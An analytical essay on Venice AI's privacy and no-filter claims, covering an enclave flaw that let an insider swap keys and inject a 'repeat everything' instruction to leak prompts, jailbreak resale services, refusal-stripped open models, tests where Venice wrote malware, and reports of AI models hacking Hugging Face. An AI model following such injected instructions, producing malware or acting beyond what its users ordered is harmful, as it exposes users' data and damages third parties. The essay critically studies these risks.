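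*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains why that was wrong. The enclave has to encrypt its answer with the user's key. In Venice's system, that key travels in an unencrypted part of the message, which Venice's own server rewrites on every request. A dishonest employee or a hacker inside Venice's servers could substitute another key and read the answers. KTibow, the researcher who reported the flaw in November, pointed out that the attacker could also insert an instruction to repeat everything said so far, which would expose the prompts too.

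Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed this. KTibow found an opening for an attack, which doesn't prove that anyone used it. Still, for about eight months, customers who chose Venice's strongest mode had to trust Venice's servers despite being told they didn't need to.

Both of Venice's partners, Phala and NEAR AI, had worse security problems that month. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. The marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. Miller reports that the breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. NEAR AI's enclave worked as intended, but the software inside it had a vulnerability. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker got past NEAR's proxy, reached a control that should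 have required a password, and ran malicious code.

A certificate shows which code is running, but not whether that code is safe. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software beneath these systems, from 2025, and of no provider that pays outsiders to find bugs in it. Users also have to trust the chip maker. Still, outsiders were able to find the flaw in Venice's encryption because they could examine how the system worked. Nobody outside Venice can check in the same way whether it deletes prompts in the ordinary private mode.

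### From "never" to Claude

In May 2024 Voorhees said that Venice would "never provide Claude LLM". Venice (2025) first moved away from that position in November 2025, when it added Nano Banana, a closed image model from Google. Its change log of December 24 announced Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast under the heading "Venice Now Hosts All Leading Frontier Models". Despite the heading, Venice relays prompts to Claude, GPT and Gemini rather than hosting them. The arrangement has continued, and Venice's *Changelog* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 among the summer's additions.

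The announcement doesn't mention the old pledge, and the only reason it gives is convenience, in the phrase "one-stop-shop". The likely motive is demand. Illia Polosukhin, a co-founder of NEAR who spoke alongside Voorhees in AlphaGrowth's recording, complained that people insist on the best model even when they only want to know how to cook soup. A company that refused to sell the best models would lose those customers to one that sold them.

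The change weakens Venice's privacy claim more than its labels suggest. When Venice raised money in July 2026, it told SiliconANGLE that it had no central store of prompts, so there was nothing to breach, subpoena or sell. But OpenAI or Anthropic may well store the prompts Venice relays to them. If Venice had been relaying prompts to GPT in the summer of 2025 without a zero-retention agreement, the preservation order would have covered its customers' prompts. In March, Voorhees recommended Venice's API to people who didn't want their agents' information "going to Sam Altman". If they choose GPT on Venice, the text still goes to Altman's company. The makers of OpenClaw, a popular agent program that works with Venice, warn their users that anonymized models are "not fully private".

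Venice's "private" label has become less informative. OpenClaw's *Venice AI*, a guide from June 2026, lists Grok under "private", although Grok is a closed model that Venice's draft classed as "anonymized" in February. Venice may have a no-retention agreement with xAI, which would fit its definition of "private". But a customer would be wrong to assume that a "private" model is an open-weight model running on Venice's own machines.

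Venice promises AI without filters, but the models it relays prompts to still have the refusals their developers built in. Selling Claude with a clear label is still defensible because it gives adults the choice Voorhees says he wants, but it is much harder to reconcile with the "never" in that promise.

### Private inference at the large companies

Voorhees and Polosukhin disagreed in March about whether the leading companies would ever offer real privacy. Polosukhin expected them to adopt secure enclaves one way or another. He argued that they need users' conversations less than before because they increasingly train on synthetic data. Voorhees doubted that the closed labs "will ever be private" and hoped open-weight models would catch up.

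Polosukhin's forecast looks better so far. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reported in late 2025 that Apple, Google and Meta were already running such systems. Cohere, a Canadian developer, now sells businesses a version that it says even it can't see into, and Kerner reports that the company plans to publish the code for auditors to check. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, after both it and Anthropic had published papers on the subject.

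These efforts undercut the idea that a large AI company has to watch its users. They don't yet give ordinary ChatGPT users much protection, since OpenAI is still testing and offers zero retention only to eligible API customers. Verification is also uneven. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper proposing an open alternative, objects that Google's closed code makes its system hard for outsiders to check, and that Anthropic's paper gives only a high-level overview with nothing to deploy. Venice's encrypted mode compares well on verification despite its flaw, because outsiders were able to find it.

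### What a provider loses when it can't read prompts

Some of the drawbacks are commercial. Voorhees said the hardest part of running Venice was that the company couldn't learn which models work for which questions, information an ordinary technology company would use to improve its product. Polosukhin described engineers who know that a request crashed a machine but can't look at the request to find out why.

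The more serious drawback is that a provider that can't read prompts can't check them for misuse. OpenAI points out that harmful intent may become clear only across several exchanges, when someone probes the safeguards repeatedly or spreads the work over several accounts. To address this, it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in August 2026. Software looks for patterns across related conversations, which stay on the customer's servers or under encryption keys that the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a problem but don't see the text. Tetali, who works at OpenAI, argues more generally in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that the same technology can serve both safety and privacy.

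Venice's proxy makes this kind of detection harder even for companies that do read prompts. Anthropic can examine a request from Venice, but because Venice removes the customer's identity, Anthropic can't reliably tell whether ten suspicious requests came from one person or ten. Venice could link requests to accounts, but it keeps no text to compare, and in its end-to-end encrypted mode it is not supposed to see the text at all.

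Venice could run an automatic check inside the enclave, much as OpenAI plans to do with its customers' encrypted data, but this would conflict with Voorhees's principles. He told Chris that the thoughts people develop with a machine are not Venice's business "to regulate and censor". A program that inspects every conversation and reports on some of them would do part of what he built Venice to avoid. He can accept a provider that sees nothing because he believes a conversation with a machine has no victim.

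## The claim that speech with a machine has no victim

When Chris asked in April 2025 how Venice balances free speech with ethical use, Voorhees rejected the premise of the question. Speech with a machine, he said, "cannot be unethical, because there is no victim", however distasteful anyone may find it. Together with an interview he gave the news site Decrypt in 2024, his answers amount to an argument in four steps:

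1. Producing content does not harm anyone.
2. Harm can follow only if someone takes a further step with the content.
3. The person who takes that step is responsible for the harm.
4. Limiting what the machine may produce is therefore unjustified.

Voorhees told Chris that the risk of later misuse is no better a reason to limit speech with a machine than to limit speech with a pencil. In comments to Decrypt, he compared such speech to searching the web for how to make a bomb. The search is the better comparison because a search engine, like a language model, can supply information the person lacked, which a pencil can't. Few people think that typing the query wrongs anybody. But a search engine points to pages that someone has already published, while a model can act more like a tutor, fitting its answer to the user's situation and helping work out what went wrong when an attempt fails.

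The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. A pharmacist who insists on a prescription can still blame the poisoner for a poisoning. Societies often punish the culprit and also restrict the supplier, if the restriction prevents enough harm to justify its drawbacks. Voorhees would have to show that the drawbacks of filters outweigh the harm they prevent, which may be true for some kinds of content and not for others. He didn't attempt this with Chris. He called the existence of such technology "categorically virtuous" and said of people worried about safety at the expense of free speech that "we don't care to address them".

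### Knowledge that someone later misuses

People usually weigh this kind of harm by *marginal risk*, the harm a model adds beyond what was already possible with other tools. Suppose 1,000 people could run a convincing email scam with a search engine, and 1,200 could do it with a chatbot. The chatbot's marginal effect is 200 more scammers, plus any extra damage the first 1,000 do because they now work faster. Voorhees's bomb comparison is quite strong on this measure, because if a short search turns up the same instructions, a chatbot's refusal frustrates curious people but barely slows down a bomber.

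One biology experiment offers some support for this view. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

The trial can't settle the question for the much stronger models released since. Even for the models it covered, a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and it provides little evidence about people who already have some training. A small increase in the number of people who can make a biological weapon could be a catastrophe, while the same increase for scams would be a nuisance.

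Hacking is a harder case for Voorhees. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos model. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. A working attack on a flaw that nobody has written about can't be looked up in a library, so the comparison with a web search gets weaker as models learn to do things that no other tool can. Mythos is a closed model, but the best open-weight models are only some months behind the closed ones.

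Criminals' use of AI has so far been more mundane. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes them using it to speed up routine work, such as drafting phishing messages, debugging code and translating what victims write. Many don't need an unfiltered model. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found that services that jailbreak commercial models still made up most of the underground market at the end of 2025. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (August 2026) reported that Kriminal.ai, a chatbot sold openly to criminals, was reselling jailbroken access to Grok.

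A newer service suggests that filters do hinder these people, though Voorhees could fairly say that filters aren't stopping them. On August 24, 2026, the security company Sophos spotted an advertisement on a hacking forum for Luciferus, which promised answers "without moral or ethical restrictions" for $35 to $75 a month. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the seller claimed to have its own model, but Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it was built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family. When the researchers asked for simple malware, they got source code, which they didn't run. The selling point is reliability, since a jailbreak stops working when the developer fixes it, but the developer can't push a fix to a copy of an open-weight model that a criminal controls.

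### What people have done with Venice

The fullest account of misuse on Venice comes from Certo, a phone security company that profits from fear of malicious apps. Taylor reports in *Unleashed AI* that people on hacking forums were recommending Venice as private and uncensored. Certo then asked Venice for a phishing email, ransomware, an Android spyware app and a program that secretly records keystrokes. Venice produced all four, adding a warning about ethical use to the ransomware. Before the spyware code, the model's output acknowledged that the request was unethical and cited instructions to answer "even if it's offensive or harmful".

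The security firm KnowBe4 relayed Certo's warning in June 2025, so the tests are at least 18 months old. They show that Venice would comply, but are weaker evidence of how much risk it adds. Taylor says ChatGPT would have refused the same requests but reports no side-by-side test, and doesn't describe anyone using the programs against a real target. CPO Magazine's *Black Hat Hackers Have Their First “Brand Name” AI Chatbot in Venice.ai* describes the help as basic, well short of automating an attack or inventing new malware. It also notes that Venice doesn't market itself to criminals. Its main concern is that more attackers would get at least competent tools from Venice.

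Venice probably adds convenience more than anything else. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* notes that unfiltered models are easy to download, but the larger ones, which generally give better results, need more powerful hardware. Venice supplies that hardware. Its subscription cost $18 a month when Certo tested it, whereas criminals' own chatbots had sold for hundreds or thousands of euros.

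Neither Certo nor CPO Magazine identifies an attack that someone carried out with Venice's help. This is only partly reassuring, because Venice says it keeps no prompts that an investigator could examine. Programmers can also pay from a cryptocurrency wallet without opening an account, according to Venice's *Introduction* to its API. Voorhees wants the law to hold the person who acts responsible, but his product makes it harder to show what that person did.

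Marginal risk also has a weakness as a defense, because every unfiltered service can point to the others and call its own contribution negligible. Each then appears to add little risk, even though criminals would have a harder time if all of them closed.

### Harm to the person asking

The lawsuits against OpenAI over suicide and delusions concern people whom the conversation itself may have hurt. Eight US state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. They also say OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has decided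 whether the allegations are true.

If they are, the victim was the user. Someone who comes to believe a delusion because a chatbot keeps confirming it has been harmed before anyone acts on it. Suicide does involve a further act, but Voorhees's third premise would then make the person who died wholly responsible.

His best reply is that adults may take risks with their own minds, as they do when they read a disturbing book or join a strict religious order. He could add that OpenAI had filters and that, if the states are right, those filters failed. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about safety. Venice advertises its lack of restrictions and makes no comparable promise of safety.

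This reply relies on the user's judgment, so it works for an adult who knows what kind of service Venice is, but not for a child or someone having a psychotic episode. Carter (2026), in *Is Venice AI Safe?*, a guide from a company that sells parental controls, says Venice is for adults only but doesn't verify age. People can also send a limited number of prompts without an account.

Legal liability is a possible alternative to filtering. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants US courts to hold companies accountable for the harm their chatbots' text causes. A company could then leave its model unfiltered and pay when it hurt someone. Most companies would probably filter more to avoid paying, but the choice would be theirs, and they would have to pay for harm that users and their families now bear.

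### Images that are themselves the injury

In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began producing "nudified" pictures. Users could upload a photo of a real person and ask Grok to replace the clothes with something transparent or skimpy. The woman in such a picture took no part in the conversation and never agreed to appear in the image. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, argue that talk of free speech was obscuring the company's responsibility for real harm.

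Voorhees's best reply is to distinguish making an image from publishing it. American law on images of adults partly supports this distinction. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, according to the US Department of Justice. In 2026 the department charged two men under the act, one of whom had allegedly published at least 240 albums of AI-generated pornography. "Posting deepfake pornography is not a victimless crime," the US attorney in Brooklyn said, according to Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026). Voorhees could accept that statement, since posting an image is a separate step from making it.

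Britain draws the line earlier. Its government decided to treat both creating and sharing such images as a "priority offence", a decision the fact-checking charity Full Fact supported in *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026). The earlier line makes sense because a realistic fake can leak or be used as a threat, and its subject usually learns of it only after it has spread. The pencil comparison is also weakest here, because people don't mistake a private sketch for a photograph.

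American prosecutors also bring charges for producing or possessing sexual images of children, not only for distributing them. In May 2024 the Justice Department announced the arrest of a Wisconsin man on charges that included producing, distributing and possessing AI-generated images of this kind. The deputy attorney general said in *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* that the department would pursue such material "no matter how that material was created".

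If the child in the image is imaginary, it is harder to say who the victim is. In an earlier Fortune investigation of sexual role-play with AI, some experts thought it might give pedophiles a less harmful outlet, while others warned that it could lead to real danger for children. They disagreed about consequences, so the absence of a victim in the conversation can't settle the dispute.

### Venice's own rules

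Venice makes exceptions to Voorhees's principle. It promises to add no restrictions to its models, but its *Error Codes* include a message for a prompt that "violates the content policy of Venice.ai or the model provider", so the company has a content policy of its own. Its API can also flag uploaded images that contain minors.

Customers can switch off Safe Mode, but Venice's *Generate Images* also describes a flag for images that don't meet Venice's terms of service, and the list of settings has no switch for that flag. Venice also reviews agents and other items that customers want to publish on its platform, and rejects some. This review fits Voorhees's argument because publishing goes beyond private use of the machine, but checking an image that only its maker has seen doesn't fit it.

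The law may leave Venice no choice about images of children, and Voorhees can obey a law without thinking it is right. He could also narrow the principle to cover conversations but not realistic sexual images of actual people. That would be much easier to defend, but somebody would have to decide which images to exclude and would sometimes get it wrong. In *Learn the difference between mainstream photo editing and stop blocking content*, an anonymous customer complained that Venice had blocked edits to a mainstream 1991 film's cover, which the customer said showed no nudity. It is unclear from the complaint whether Venice or a model provider set the rule. In the Venice help page *Why are my videos being blocked?*, Jack attributes video blocks entirely to the companies that make the models.

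### When the software acts

Voorhees has described AI agents as "autonomous entities" that "operate independently", a description Chris read back to him. He hopes they will handle preliminary diagnoses as well as paperwork and bills. Venice has supported this use since at least February 2026, when it announced that it was available as a skill, or add-on, for OpenClaw (Venice, 2026).

If a chatbot writes a threatening email, a person still has to send it, but an agent with access to that person's account can write and send it itself. Stopping the agent from sending the email doesn't prevent anyone from thinking, reading or writing anything, so "censorship" is the wrong word for a filter on what agents do.

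Voorhees can answer that the person who sets an agent to work is responsible for it, as an employer is for an employee. That answer covers a user who orders a fraud, but it is less satisfying when the agent does something its user neither ordered nor foresaw. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, says many technology companies responded to a string of AI hacks by working on models that better refuse dangerous requests. In one of those incidents, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A business whose systems an agent has damaged is a victim, whoever is legally liable.

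### Open weights and hosted services

Voorhees's argument is part of a wider dispute over whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models. His side has good arguments that don't depend on the no-victim claim. Open weights let small teams compete, and he told Chris that developers like Dolphin and Mistral were making "increasingly competitive models without massive resources". Outsiders can also examine a published model on their own machines, as the Oversight Board did with DeepSeek's. And no government can recall a downloaded copy, which matters more since the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 made losing access a practical concern.

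Supporters of open weights also suspect the motives behind safety rules. In September 2026, European start-ups accused their US rivals of using safety to entrench themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because costly rules favor companies that can afford lawyers and testing teams. But a rule can address a real danger even if the company lobbying for it expects to profit.

The main argument against publication is that the developer can't recall the weights either, even after finding a dangerous ability in the model. Outsiders can also remove the model's refusals, sometimes within a month of its release. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with their refusals removed, according to a count Transformer reported in November 2026. Wright describes a start-up called Abliteration that sells AI that "doesn't say no". On August 31 it launched an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight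 model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released that same month.

A developer can forbid harmful uses in the license. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it studied disclosed which uses they prohibited. A developer can sue someone who breaks the license, but the license doesn't stop a criminal who has a copy of the weights from misusing the model.

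Someone can accept all the arguments for open weights and still want Venice to filter what it hosts. Publishing weights is permanent, whereas a host can add a filter, narrow it after complaints or remove it. The filter wouldn't affect anyone who runs the same model at home, so it wouldn't give the host or the government control over the technology. This is close to Hartford's view that filters belong with the businesses that provide a service. A host's filter would mostly affect people who can't run a large model themselves, whose abilities Venice increases the most, for good or ill.

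Voorhees could object that only people with expensive hardware would then be free to ask what they like. This is a serious objection to a broad filter that makes models refuse requests for political flyers. It is much weaker against a short list of banned requests, such as those for working malware, help with weapons that could kill thousands, and sexual images of real people without their consent. Venice could refuse those requests in its ordinary private mode, where its servers handle the text anyway, and leave its customers free to discuss politics, religion, drugs and sex. Its end-to-end encrypted mode would need a check inside the enclave, which Voorhees's principles rule out.
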